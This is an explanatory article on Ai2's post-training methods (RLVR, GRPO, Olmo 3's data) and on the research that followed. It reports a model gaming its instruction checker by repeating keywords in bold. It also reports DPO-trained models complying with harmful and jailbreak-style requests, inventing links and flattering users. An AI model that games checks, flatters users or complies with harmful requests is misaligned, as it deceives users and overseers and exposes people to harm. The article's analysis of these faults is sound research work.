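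In a problem like those in GSM8K, a baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 30 rolls, and the model must work out how many remain. The model writes out its working and ends with 18. The checker compares the last number in the response with the stored answer and gives a reward of 10 because they match. If the log-probability of this response is 8 higher than under the reference model, and β is 0.05, the value Ai2 used for the final 8B model, the penalty is 0.4 and the total reward is 9.6. A response that ends with 16 and has the same penalty gets −0.4. PPO then compares each total with the value model's estimate. If that estimate was 6, the first response did 3.6 better than expected and becomes more likely, while the second did 6.4 worse and becomes less likely.

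The checker grades only the last number in a response, not the steps leading to it. A response that reaches 18 through two errors that cancel out still receives a reward of 10. If a response correctly gives 18 but then mentions the 30 rolls sold, it receives no reward, because 30 is now the last number.

The training set had 29,946 prompts:

| Source | Prompts | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|
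| GSM8K training set | 7,473 | Compares the last number with the stored answer |
| MATH training set | 7,500 | Tries three ways of finding the final answer, then compares it |
| Instructions with constraints | 14,973 | Runs a function written for that constraint, such as a word count |

For the third group, Ai2 took instructions from the Tülu 2 SFT mixture and added constraints from IFEval's list. Each of the three groups therefore closely resembles one of the development tests. The GSM8K prompts begin with the same worked examples that Ai2 used in the evaluation. Higher scores on these three tests show that the training worked, but are weak evidence of wider ability.

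### What the ablations found

Most of the experiments trained on GSM8K alone. Starting the value model from a general reward model gave better GSM8K and average scores than starting it from the DPO model. However, in *Grouped Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, a page of documentation for its training code, Ai2 suspects that starting from a general reward model held back a later PPO run on another model, and that a reward model trained on correct and incorrect outcomes would have worked better.

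Adding the reward model's scores to the checker's reward made results worse on GSM8K and noisier on average. Starting RLVR from the SFT model instead of the DPO model led to the same reward on the training problems, but the model had to move further from its starting point and usually scored lower on the test.

Lowering β also let the model drift further, and average scores usually fell as drift increased. The one exception was a set of runs in which the model that drifted furthest had the best average. Some 8B runs reached 89.4 on GSM8K and 84.8 on IFEval, higher than the released model, but lost more on other benchmarks.

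### Gains at three sizes

These are the scores before and after RLVR, from late 2024 for the two smaller models and January 2025 for the 405B model. The 405B average covers ten tests, and the other averages cover twelve.

| Test | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.3 → 87.6 | 93.5 → 93.5 | 94.2 → 95.5 |
| MATH | 42.0 → 43.7 | 62.3 → 63.0 | 59.9 → 67.3 |
| IFEval | 81.1 → 82.4 | 82.6 → 83.2 | 85.0 → 86.0 |
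| Average | 64.4 → 64.8 | 75.9 → 76.0 | 79.6 → 80.7 |

The 8B model improved on all three target benchmarks (GSM8K, MATH and IFEval), but its overall average rose by only 0.4 points, partly because safety scores fell. Ai2 chose the final 8B checkpoint by its MATH and IFEval scores, which slightly inflates those two gains. The 70B model hardly changed. Its KL divergence from the DPO model stayed below 1 throughout the run, probably because of a low learning rate, and its GSM8K score had little room to rise.

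The 405B run used only the MATH training set. Ai2 dropped GSM8K because the model had nearly mastered it, and the constraints because they had not helped much in early runs. Training lasted 75 steps and ended when the compute ran out, while the MATH score was still rising.

Ai2's *Scaling the Tülu 3 post-training recipes* (2025) reports that RLVR improved MATH scores more at larger scale, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had also found with its model DeepSeek-R1. The Tülu 3 results are weak evidence for this. From the smallest model to the largest, the gains were 1.7, 0.7 and 7.4 points, so they did not rise steadily with size, and the largest model was trained on different data. DPO had also lowered the largest model's MATH score from 63.4 to 59.9, so nearly half of its 7.4-point gain only restored what DPO had lost.

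### Open Instruct

Ai2 runs all of this with Open Instruct, which now contains code for SFT, DPO, and RLVR with either PPO or a newer algorithm, GRPO. *Welcome to Open Instruct* links to versions of the Tülu 3 models and Ai2's own OLMo 2 models from each stage of training. Ai2 no longer maintains the evaluation code in the repository and points users to a separate tool, OLMES.

Reinforcement learning alternates between writing responses and learning from them, and each job suits a different memory layout. Open Instruct gives each job its own GPUs and runs both at once, so less hardware sits idle. In the 405B run, 16 GPUs wrote responses and 240 trained the model. A round of writing took about 550 seconds and a round of training about 1,500. Running both at once means the model learns from responses written by a slightly older version of itself. Ai2 kept this lag constant by always training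 on the second-latest batch, which makes runs easier to reproduce.

The team also found an error that had lowered the quality of its SFT models. When memory is short, training code splits a batch into parts, processes them separately and combines the results. The widely used Transformers library averaged the loss within each part and then averaged those averages. If one part holds a response of 10 tokens and the other a response of 1,000, each response contributes half of the loss, so a token in the short one counts 100 times as much as a token in the long one. Ai2 noticed the error because models trained with Open Instruct scored lower than models trained with other code. It fixed the problem by summing the losses of all tokens without dividing, and adjusting the learning rate.

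In February 2025 Ai2 released Tülu 3.1 8B, which it trained with GRPO and which beat Tülu 3 8B on almost every test. GRPO has no value model. It samples a group of responses to each prompt and scores each one against the others:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If two of eight responses are correct and earn a reward of 10, while the others earn 0, the mean is 2.5 and the standard deviation is 4.33. The correct responses get an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. The current code skips such groups to save time. The code can train a model about as good as Tülu 3.1 on a single machine, with six GPUs for training and two for sampling.

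### How new was it?

The *Tülu 3* paper introduces RLVR as "a novel method". The name was new, but the idea had several predecessors, which the paper credits in its related-work section. In the STaR line of work, a model writes out its reasoning and then trains on the attempts that led to the right answer. Other researchers had rewarded models for code that ran correctly. VinePPO (2024) had combined a version of PPO with a simple right-or-wrong reward on GSM8K and MATH. With Tülu 3, Ai2 extended the approach to instruction following, tested it as one stage in training a general assistant, and published everything needed to repeat it.

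DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, two months after the first Tülu 3 models. R1 was trained with GRPO, which DeepSeek had introduced in its 2024 DeepSeekMath paper, so it belonged to a separate line of work. DeepSeek also showed that reinforcement learning could start from a base model, without SFT first. In Tülu 3, RLVR was a short last step that added less than half a point to the 8B average. After R1, large-scale reinforcement learning became the main way to improve reasoning, and researchers adopted Ai2's term RLVR for it. Ai2 later relied on RLVR much more heavily in Olmo 3.

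### New constraints

Ai2 ran the first tests of how far RLVR generalizes. IFEval uses 25 kinds of constraint, and Tülu 3 was trained on the same kinds. Ai2 wrote 52 others for an unseen test, IFEval-OOD, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. Tülu 3 8B scored 82.4 on IFEval and 24.3 on IFEval-OOD, and the 70B model scored 83.2 and 27.8. Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct models of the same sizes also scored low on IFEval-OOD, at 26.1 and 34.5.

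Some of this gap exists because several of the new constraints are harder. Comparing models on the same test is more informative. When Ai2 removed the persona-driven data from SFT, the 8B model's IFEval score fell from 72.8 to 53.6, but its IFEval-OOD score barely changed, going from 17.6 to 18.0. The data helped only with the familiar constraints.

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, turned this finding into a public benchmark, IFBench, with 58 new constraints and 300 prompts. Tülu 3 8B scored 28.9. The team then wrote 29 more constraints for training only, combined several in each prompt, and ran GRPO on the Tülu 3 8B DPO model:

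| Test | Tülu 3 8B after DPO | After GRPO on constraints |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K | 84.3 | 83.2 |
| MMLU | 68.7 | 66.4 |

Training on more varied constraints did help the model follow unseen ones. But the model also learned to satisfy the checker at the expense of answering the request. In one example, a user asks how much a flower shop should cut its prices, and requires certain keywords and a minimum length. The model responds by repeating the keywords in bold. When GPT-4.1 judged responses with the constraints left out of the prompt, it rated those from before this training higher.

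As a remedy, the researchers raised the reward for responses that passed the checker if a reward model scored them well, and lowered it if not. The AlpacaEval 2 score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score fell to 30, losing most of its earlier gain. After an earlier ablation, Ai2 had advised against mixing in reward-model scores. The two results are compatible because the ablation used maths problems, where a correct answer is most of what a user wants, whereas satisfying a word count is only a small part of answering well.

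### Rewards that carry no information

In *Spurious Rewards* (June 2025), Shao, Li and colleagues used GRPO with five different rewards to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The group included two Tülu 3 authors, Lambert and Hannaneh Hajishirzi. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH.

| Reward | What earns it | Gain in points |
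|---|---|---|
| Correct label | The right answer | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | The model's own most common answer in 64 earlier attempts | +27.1 |
| Incorrect label | A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip | +21.4 |
| Format | Any answer in the expected box | +13.8 |

Assigning rewards at random produced almost three-quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers. The effect was largely specific to Qwen models. Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little from random or incorrect rewards, and some got worse.

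Part of the explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math learned in pretraining to solve many maths problems by writing Python code, although it can't run the code. Responses with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without it. Training raised the share of responses with code from 65% to over 90%, even with spurious rewards.

Even a random reward can strengthen a model's existing habits. In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, which GRPO inherits from PPO. Without clipping, the reward's random pushes up and down should cancel out. With a limit of 20% per update, raising a token's probability from 1% brings no further benefit past 1.2%, while a token at 90% can rise to 100% without reaching its limit. Training therefore drifts towards what the model already tends to do.

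Other researchers suspect that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Results on AIME, a competition for US high-school students, fit that suspicion. On the 2024 problems, random and incorrect rewards each raised the score by 10.2 points. On the 2025 problems, which postdate the models' training data, the gains from all rewards other than correct labels ranged from −0.4 to 4.5 points. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the effect to memorization shortcuts in particular layers of the network. However, its analysis counts every question that the model got wrong before RLVR and right afterwards as leaked, which assumes much of its conclusion. Both explanations may be true, since a memorized answer is also one the model already tends to produce.

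Tülu 3's gains probably have a different source, because its base model was Llama. This is only an inference, since Ai2's ablations did not include a random reward. The *Spurious Rewards* paper, in its version for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, recommends that all future work include a random-reward control and test several model families.

### Does RLVR add ability?

If a coin flip can raise a maths score by 21 points, most of the ability must have been in the model already. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether the same is true of RLVR with correct rewards. They used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$ on each attempt, this is

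$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that succeeds 1% of the time will almost certainly fail on a single attempt, but has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. Testing with a large number of attempts, $k$, therefore shows whether a model can solve a problem at all, while $k=1$ shows how reliably it does so.

The researchers compared base models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen models of up to 32B, with their RLVR-trained versions on maths. The trained models scored higher at $k=1$, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as $k$ grew. On Minerva, a set of science and maths problems, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at $k=128$. Results in programming and visual reasoning followed the same pattern.

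Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest GSM8K problems that it had solved, and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them, so lucky guesses don't explain the base model's success. They conclude that RLVR makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, but also makes it lose some rare ones. Distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's solutions, did add new solutions.

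In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), Chen, Zheng and colleagues accept the measurements but dispute the conclusion. RLVR typically samples eight responses per problem. If even one is correct, the model would almost certainly solve the problem within 256 attempts, so further training on it can't raise pass@256 and can only make the responses more alike. On two hard benchmarks, training from epoch 5 to epoch 20 raised pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% but cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

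The team then followed the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model learned to solve some of them during ordinary RLVR, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems, which hid the gain. Some apparent gains could be luck, because 256 failures don't prove that the base model can't solve a problem. A model with a 0.2% chance of success per attempt will fail all 256 about 60% of the time.

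Training only on problems with no correct response avoided the losses and raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. A refined version of this method raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3% on AIME 2025, a gain of only three problems out of 30, and by less than half a point on the other three benchmarks. These results are better evidence that ordinary RLVR needlessly lowers pass@256 than that RLVR creates new ability. All the experiments used 7B-scale models and a single training set.

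Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) report larger gains in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Across five models, plain RLVR lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points on average, while their method raised it by 9.8. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of what the model could solve, finetuned it on a teacher's solutions to them, and then ran GRPO. The finetuning gives GRPO some correct attempts to learn from on problems the model would otherwise always fail. But the new solutions came from a teacher, so the result is consistent with Yue and colleagues' finding about distillation.

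Studies of models' internals have also produced mixed results. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that had no measurable link to reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that RLVR changes a model's final output probabilities but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors. These findings don't contradict each other, because the studies measured different things.

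Part of the dispute is over what counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) starts from the fact that a long solution needs every step to be right. If a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time, independently of the others, it will need about 27,000 attempts per success. If training raises the rate to 90% per step, it will need about eight. The model has learned no new kind of step, and the base model could in principle have found the same solution, but the problem is now easy to solve when before it was practically impossible.

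## 2025 to 2026: Olmo 3, the RLHF Book and open post-training after Tülu

With Tülu 3, Ai2 had published the post-training recipe for a model whose pretraining data Meta kept private. Ai2 then turned to its own base models so that both stages would be open. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes how Ai2 applied Tülu 3's practices to the OLMo 2 models, whose pretraining data is public, using permissively licensed post-training data and a longer RLVR stage. Olmo 3 followed in November 2025, in 7B and 32B sizes.

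Ai2 pretrained Olmo 3 on about 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other text, then on another 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen particular skills. The second set includes instructions and worked reasoning, so the base model is trained on some kinds of data once reserved for post-training. Ai2 released the data and the checkpoints from every stage.

Ai2 post-trained the base model in three ways. Olmo 3 Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly. Olmo 3 RL-Zero skips SFT and DPO and goes straight to reinforcement learning. RL-Zero is useful for disputes like the one over random rewards, where outsiders could not check whether Qwen had seen the test problems. Outsiders can search Olmo 3's pretraining data, and Ai2 removed overlaps with those data from the RL-Zero training set.

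### What Dolci kept from Tülu 3

Ai2 calls the post-training data Dolci. The SFT set for the 7B Think model has 2,268,468 examples, more than twice as many as Tülu 3's. It reuses much of Tülu 3's material, including chats from WildChat and Open Assistant, the Aya examples in other languages, and prompts from all three safety datasets. But maths, science and code now make up about 72% of the examples, and safety makes up about 4%, down from 12% in Tülu 3.

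The responses changed more than the prompts did. A reasoning model needs examples with a thinking trace, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Ai2 took the traces mostly from two open-weights models, Alibaba's QwQ-32B for maths, code and precise instructions, and DeepSeek R1 for chat and safety. It often kept up to 16 solutions to the same problem. Closed models no longer wrote most of the responses, though GPT-4.1 wrote test cases for the code.

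For preference data, Ai2 adopted the method of Geng and colleagues, who had paired responses from a small model with those from an even smaller one. The old procedure used a judge and a large pool of models, which did not suit Olmo 3 Think because few models had public thinking traces. Ai2 therefore used Qwen 3 32B to generate every chosen response and Qwen 3 0.6B to generate every rejected one, for 200,000 prompts.

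An experiment in *Olmo 3* shows that a model can learn from the contrast between chosen and rejected responses even when imitating the chosen ones makes it worse. A 7B SFT checkpoint averaged 70.3 on ten reasoning and knowledge tests. More SFT on the chosen responses lowered the average to 64.5, probably because those responses were worse than its earlier training data. DPO on the same responses, each paired with a rejected one, instead raised the average to 72.9.

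### Longer reinforcement learning

For this stage, Olmo 3 Think used about 105,000 prompts, three and a half times as many as Tülu 3, and added code and general chat. A program checks code by running test cases. Chat responses often have no correct answer to check against, so Qwen 3 32B scores them from 0 to 1. The stage is therefore no longer purely RLVR, and for chat it has an old weakness of model-based scoring, which is that the model being trained can learn to exploit the judge's biases.

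Ai2 also dropped the KL penalty, which had been part of the recipe since InstructGPT, and reports that training stayed stable without it. In addition, it simplified GRPO's advantage, which no longer divides by the standard deviation of the group:

$$A_i = r_i - \text{mean}(r)$$

The old formula divided by the standard deviation, which gave extra weight to problems the model solved almost always or almost never. Suppose correct responses earn 1 and incorrect ones 0. If one response in eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65 under the old formula and 0.875 under the new one, which omits this step. If half the group is correct, each correct response has an advantage of 1.0 under the old formula and 0.5 under the new one.

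Olmo 3's responses averaged more than 10,000 tokens, so Ai2 used most of the machines to generate them. The 32B run had 20 machines generating responses and 8 training the model, and the training machines still spent 75% of their time waiting. In Tülu 3's 405B run, nearly all the GPUs had been used for training. Ai2 increased throughput up to fourfold by updating the models that generated the responses mid-response, instead of waiting for them to finish.

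These are the late-2025 scores of the 7B Think model, each an average of three runs. LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| IFBench | 30.0 | 28.3 | 41.6 |
| MMLU | 74.9 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Safety | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |

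DPO produced the largest gains in maths and code, and reinforcement learning the largest in instruction following. Unlike in Tülu 3, the safety average rose at each stage. The Instruct models developed differently.

### Tracing harmful compliance to preference pairs

Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, asked whether one can tell what a preference dataset will teach a model before training on it. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) examines this question using the 259,922 preference pairs that Ai2 made for Olmo 3 Instruct.

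They began by finetuning Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci's SFT data. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on its activations, the numbers that pass between the layers of the network. A sparse autoencoder breaks these down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to a recognisable concept, such as refusal or religious text. The researchers grouped features that tend to be active together and ran every preference pair through the model. For pair $i$ and a group of features $R_m$, they computed

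$$u_{i,m} = \frac{1}{|R_m|}\sum_{g \in R_m}\Big(\mathbf{1}\{c_{i,g} > \tau\} - \mathbf{1}\{r_{i,g} > \tau\}\Big)$$

where $c_{i,g}$ is the share of tokens in the chosen response on which feature $g$ is active, $r_{i,g}$ is the same for the rejected response, and $\tau$ is a small threshold. Suppose a group has ten refusal features. If one passes the threshold only in the chosen response and six only in the rejected one, $u$ is −0.5, and the pair teaches the model to refuse less.

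The next step was to sort the pairs into 512 topics and compare the average $u$ within each topic with the average outside it. If refusal averages −0.5 on one topic and −0.1 on the rest, the difference is −0.4. The subtraction matters because chosen responses may be longer than rejected ones on every topic, which would make almost any feature more likely to appear in them. Effects were discarded if they did not have the same sign in both halves of the data.

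Bhalla and colleagues then ran DPO and measured which features had become more or less common in the model's responses. The predictions explained 90% of the variance in these changes. A second version of the method, which looks for effects tied to particular kinds of prompt, explained 58%. Both figures come from prompts in Dolci, so they measure how well the method predicts behaviour on familiar material.

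As predicted, the model refused less after DPO, complying with more harmful requests on standard tests such as HarmBench. The same happened with Olmo 3 7B, Olmo 3.1 32B and a 70B Llama model trained on Tülu 3's data, for which Ai2's own scores had shown a decline. The DPO models also refused fewer harmless requests than the SFT models, so DPO had made them more likely to answer requests in general.

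Part of the cause was visible in individual preference pairs. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a summary of the research, describes a prompt that casts the model as a rogue AI in a world without ethics and asks it to find a drug dealer. The chosen response plays along, and the rejected one refuses. The trained model similarly tried to comply when asked to help a novelist describe an illegal weapon modification, a request the SFT model had refused.

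The way Ai2 made the pairs may explain how such examples got in. For much of the Instruct data, the rule labels the stronger model's response as chosen, regardless of whether it is harmful. If the stronger model complies with a jailbreak and the weaker one refuses, the pair rewards compliance. This explanation is an inference from the recipe, and Goodfire's experiments did not test it separately.

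The method also found behaviour that testers would be unlikely to look for. After DPO, the model gave more links when asked about sensitive topics, and nearly all of them were invented. It also flattered users who asked nonsensical physics questions. It enthusiastically wrote fan fiction about characters who pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, because Dolci contains a cluster of preference pairs in which the chosen response is such a story and the rejected one is a refusal.

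### Which repairs worked

Bhalla and colleagues compared four ways to stop a model from learning an unwanted concept. Data filtering removes the examples, or the tokens within them, that carry the concept. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that asks for the behaviour, so that the model ties the behaviour to the instruction, which is then left out in use. Activation steering shifts the model's activations during training. Reward shaping subtracts a score for the concept from the reward:

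$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y)$$

Here $s$ measures how strongly a response expresses the concept, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. If a response wins only because it complies, the correction removes most of the reward for complying. Reversing the term's sign strengthens a behaviour instead.

To check that the repairs worked at all, the researchers first deliberately introduced a fault by rewriting about 5% of the training data to mention goblins. The model then mentioned goblins in about half of its responses. All four methods reduced how often it did so.

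Restoring refusals was harder. Reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests across the four models without also increasing needless ones, while keeping much of DPO's gain on other tests. Filtering can at best stop the model from learning an unwanted behavior, but a larger $\lambda$ can make the model refuse more than the data alone would teach. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement. Steering the chosen responses towards refusal tended to backfire because the model learned to counteract the shift. Steering the rejected responses worked better.

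The narrower faults mostly remained after the repairs. The best repair reduced the invented links, the physics flattery and the fan fiction on average, but only the reduction in links was statistically significant. Filtering fan fiction out of the preference data did not stop the model from producing it, probably because the SFT data contain a larger cluster of the same kind.

Goodfire, which sells a platform built on the method, describes the result as a way to keep the performance gain without the loss of safety. The paper supports that claim for general refusals, but not for every fault the method can find. The refusal result came mainly from changing the training objective rather than from cleaning the dataset.

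The researchers could not have done this with released weights alone. They needed the individual pairs to find the cause, the SFT checkpoint to see how the model behaved before DPO, and the recipe to rerun DPO with one change. Ai2 quotes Leon Bergen, one of the paper's lead authors, as saying that the team "didn't have to guess" which part of the pipeline caused an effect.

In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels also found that safety-related values in Olmo 3 7B Instruct rose during SFT and fell during DPO. They predicted changes in values from the preference data alone, with a rank correlation of 0.741. An earlier study by Goodfire found that after SFT, OLMo 2 7B refused harmful requests that had a formatting instruction attached, but after DPO it complied with them. The problem has therefore appeared in three generations of Ai2's preference data, but the rise in Olmo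 3 Think's safety average shows that DPO need not cause it.

### The RLHF Book and Interconnects

Much of the practical knowledge behind these recipes never appears in papers. Lambert, who also worked on Olmo 3, has tried to write it down in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, usually called the RLHF Book, which is free online. It covers reward models, reinforcement learning algorithms, DPO, synthetic data and evaluation, and is now a general book on post-training despite its title. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk given at Cornell in November, Lambert (2026) still calls it the RLHF Book and takes diagrams of that year's newest recipes from its third chapter.

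The book acknowledges problems with the assumption behind reward models that one number can represent what people want. People's preferences change with context and over time. Combining the preferences of many people is harder still, since social choice theory shows that no voting rule can satisfy every reasonable requirement at once. The book also distinguishes over-optimisation failures that users notice, such as refusing harmless requests, from those that researchers can plot, where the reward keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls.

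The book also discusses character training, which shapes the manner of a model's responses more than their content. *Open Character Training* (2025), which Lambert co-wrote, presents a method for giving a model a chosen persona by training it on responses and self-descriptions that follow a written list of traits. Lambert also led RewardBench (March 2024), which tests whether reward models score better responses above worse ones, and contributed to its harder successor, RewardBench 2 (June 2025).

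His newsletter, Interconnects, covers the same topics faster and with more opinion. In *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* (2026), Lambert lists six questions that researchers have badly neglected, including character training, public reinforcement learning environments and scaling laws for reinforcement learning. He wants to know how a model's personality affects safety and trust. Goodfire's experiments are a small example of why this needs study. When Bhalla and colleagues used reward shaping to make a model more playful, its scores on general tests fell roughly in proportion to the strength of the trait.

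### Can open groups still afford the full recipe?

Lambert argues that complete post-training at the frontier is quickly moving out of reach for open groups, as pretraining had by early 2023. He cites estimates by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining's share of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing power falls from 67% in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while post-training's share rises from 5% to 55%. The later figures are projections, but the trend fits Ai2's experience.

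*Olmo 3* puts the cost of the first 32B Think model at about $2.75 million, for 56 days on 1,024 GPUs. Post-training took about nine of those days. Ai2 then continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs to make Olmo 3.1 Think, which would add about $226,000 at the same hourly price per GPU. Ai2 stopped for lack of compute while scores were still rising, as it had with Tülu 3 405B.

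Training on newer tasks takes more compute because a model must act for a long time before it receives a reward. Lambert presents figures from Microsoft in which the median attempt at a maths or science problem took 7 minutes, while the median attempt at a software engineering task took 93 minutes and 249 turns.

The recipes have also multiplied. Lambert traces a change that began with MiMo-V2-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, and spread to DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Developers start from a shared SFT model and train a separate specialist for each domain, such as maths or coding. They then merge the specialists into one model by multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The final model, called the student, writes its own responses, and the specialist for that domain acts as the teacher. In its usual form, on-policy distillation minimises

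$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $y_{<t}$ is the response before token $t$. RLVR gives one reward for a whole response, but here the student learns at every token how its probabilities differ from the teacher's. Because the student writes the responses, it also gets corrections for its own mistakes.

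Using separate specialist models avoids some conflicts between skills, like the one Ai2 found between satisfying constraints and answering well. But each specialist needs its own reinforcement learning run, which makes the complete recipe harder for a small group to repeat. Lambert thinks this problem can be solved with enough money and commitment. Studying a single stage is still affordable, as Goodfire's experiments on an 8B model show.

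Lambert was still at Ai2 when the Olmo 3 paper came out in December 2025, but he has since left. By November 2026 he was executive director of Trillium Labs, which he describes as his new post-training non-profit. Ai2's website still listed Tülu 3 beside Olmo among its open models in September 2026, but Ai2's newer recipes use the Olmo name. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning code is in Open Instruct, while SFT has moved to OLMo-core, a codebase that runs it eight times as fast.

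### Should developers release model weights?

In *Open Language Models* (2026), an October lecture to an AI safety class at Harvard, Lambert said he builds open models partly because he thinks openness helps safety and long-term innovation by letting outsiders study how the models work. He also argued that the United States is losing its hold on the scientific community by keeping its best models closed, and said it feels right to share the benefits of AI widely. He noted that other supporters worry more about a few companies controlling a powerful technology. In June, Lambert and Xu (2026) had argued in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* that a ban would be a grave error because open source is secure and drives economic growth.

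Critics of open models point out that nobody can recall a model once it has been downloaded. A company that runs a closed model can screen requests for help with hacking or biological weapons and shut down accounts. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, notes that downloaded models have no such filters, and that researchers have found it surprisingly easy to retrain a safe open model to comply with harmful requests. In September 2026, Anthropic made this case against GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, calling the model a major cyberattack risk. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome because it sells closed models, but that does not determine whether the argument is sound.

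Licences are a weak substitute for control. Some set conditions on use, and GLM-5.3's requires a security review for companies with revenue above $10 billion, but Lambert points out that many such terms are untested in court. Better safety training doesn't solve the problem either, since anyone with the weights can train it away. By the end of October, Lambert was publicly reconsidering his position. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) describes that month's wave of serious software vulnerabilities as the moment AI's cyber risks began to materialise.

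The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of release. The risk comes from the weights, whether or not the training data are public, and is greatest for the most capable models. The scientific benefit comes largely from the data and intermediate checkpoints. Goodfire got its results with models of 7B to 70B parameters, well behind the frontier. A powerful model released as weights alone carries most of the risk and offers researchers much less than Olmo 3 does. A rule that treated all open models alike would not account for this difference.
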